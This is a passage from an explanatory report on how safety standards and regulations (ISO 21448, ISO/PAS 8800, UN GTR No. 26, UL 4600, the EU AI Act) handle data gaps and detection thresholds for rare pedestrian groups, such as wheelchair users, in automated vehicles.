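How many false alarms one miss should count as is a value judgement. If engineers chose nine, the threshold would be 0.1 and the original range would already settle the decision. Many people would choose a much higher number when someone could die. None of this helps if the range is wrong. A detector that has grouped a wheelchair user with thousands of carts may report a range of 0.01 to 0.03, and then even the most cautious of these rules would leave the speed unchanged.

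### What standards and laws require

Two technical standards deal with this kind of gap. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without any part of the vehicle failing. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for reducing the unknown hazardous ones to an acceptable level. It also requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can start a dangerous reaction. Rain is a common candidate, and a wheelchair or a reflective jacket could be one too. Patel and Jung note that the standard's own example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not state what would hold in another.

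ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles, is more specific about data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it asks developers to look for shortcomings in their datasets throughout development and to link each safety requirement to matching data requirements. Patel and Jung explain that if a system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, developers must identify this and report it to the team responsible for the larger system. A company that found no wheelchair users in its data would have good reason to treat that gap as such a case.

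The standard leaves others to set the acceptable miss rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues try to address part of this problem by turning dataset properties into measurable indicators.

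Vehicle regulations have moved in a similar direction. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies the global text as UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also requires simulated, track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. The drafts rely more on these elements than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

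This approach suits rare groups better than a fixed test with one type of mannequin, which can't cover them all. It also gives the manufacturer considerable freedom to choose which groups to examine. Earlier rules were more concrete but narrower. Hoss and colleagues describe a UN regulation for motorway lane-keeping systems that suggests testing small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' view. The voluntary American standard UL 4600 requires rates of missed objects and false alarms as evidence.

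Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit rule on data gaps. It requires that the data for high-risk AI systems be sufficiently representative, and that developers identify gaps and plan how to address them. As adopted in 2024, however, the Act exempts products under EU vehicle-approval law, including ordinary cars, from these duties. The European Commission must instead take the requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI.

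Article 10 requires representative data but does not mention calibrated confidence scores. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on managing uncertainty and on choosing metrics and thresholds, but its clause headings do not mention calibration or subgroups. A manufacturer could set a limit on calibration error for each group under those clauses and include the measured error in its UN safety case. It would have no measurement to include for a group with no data, and an approval authority could ask why.
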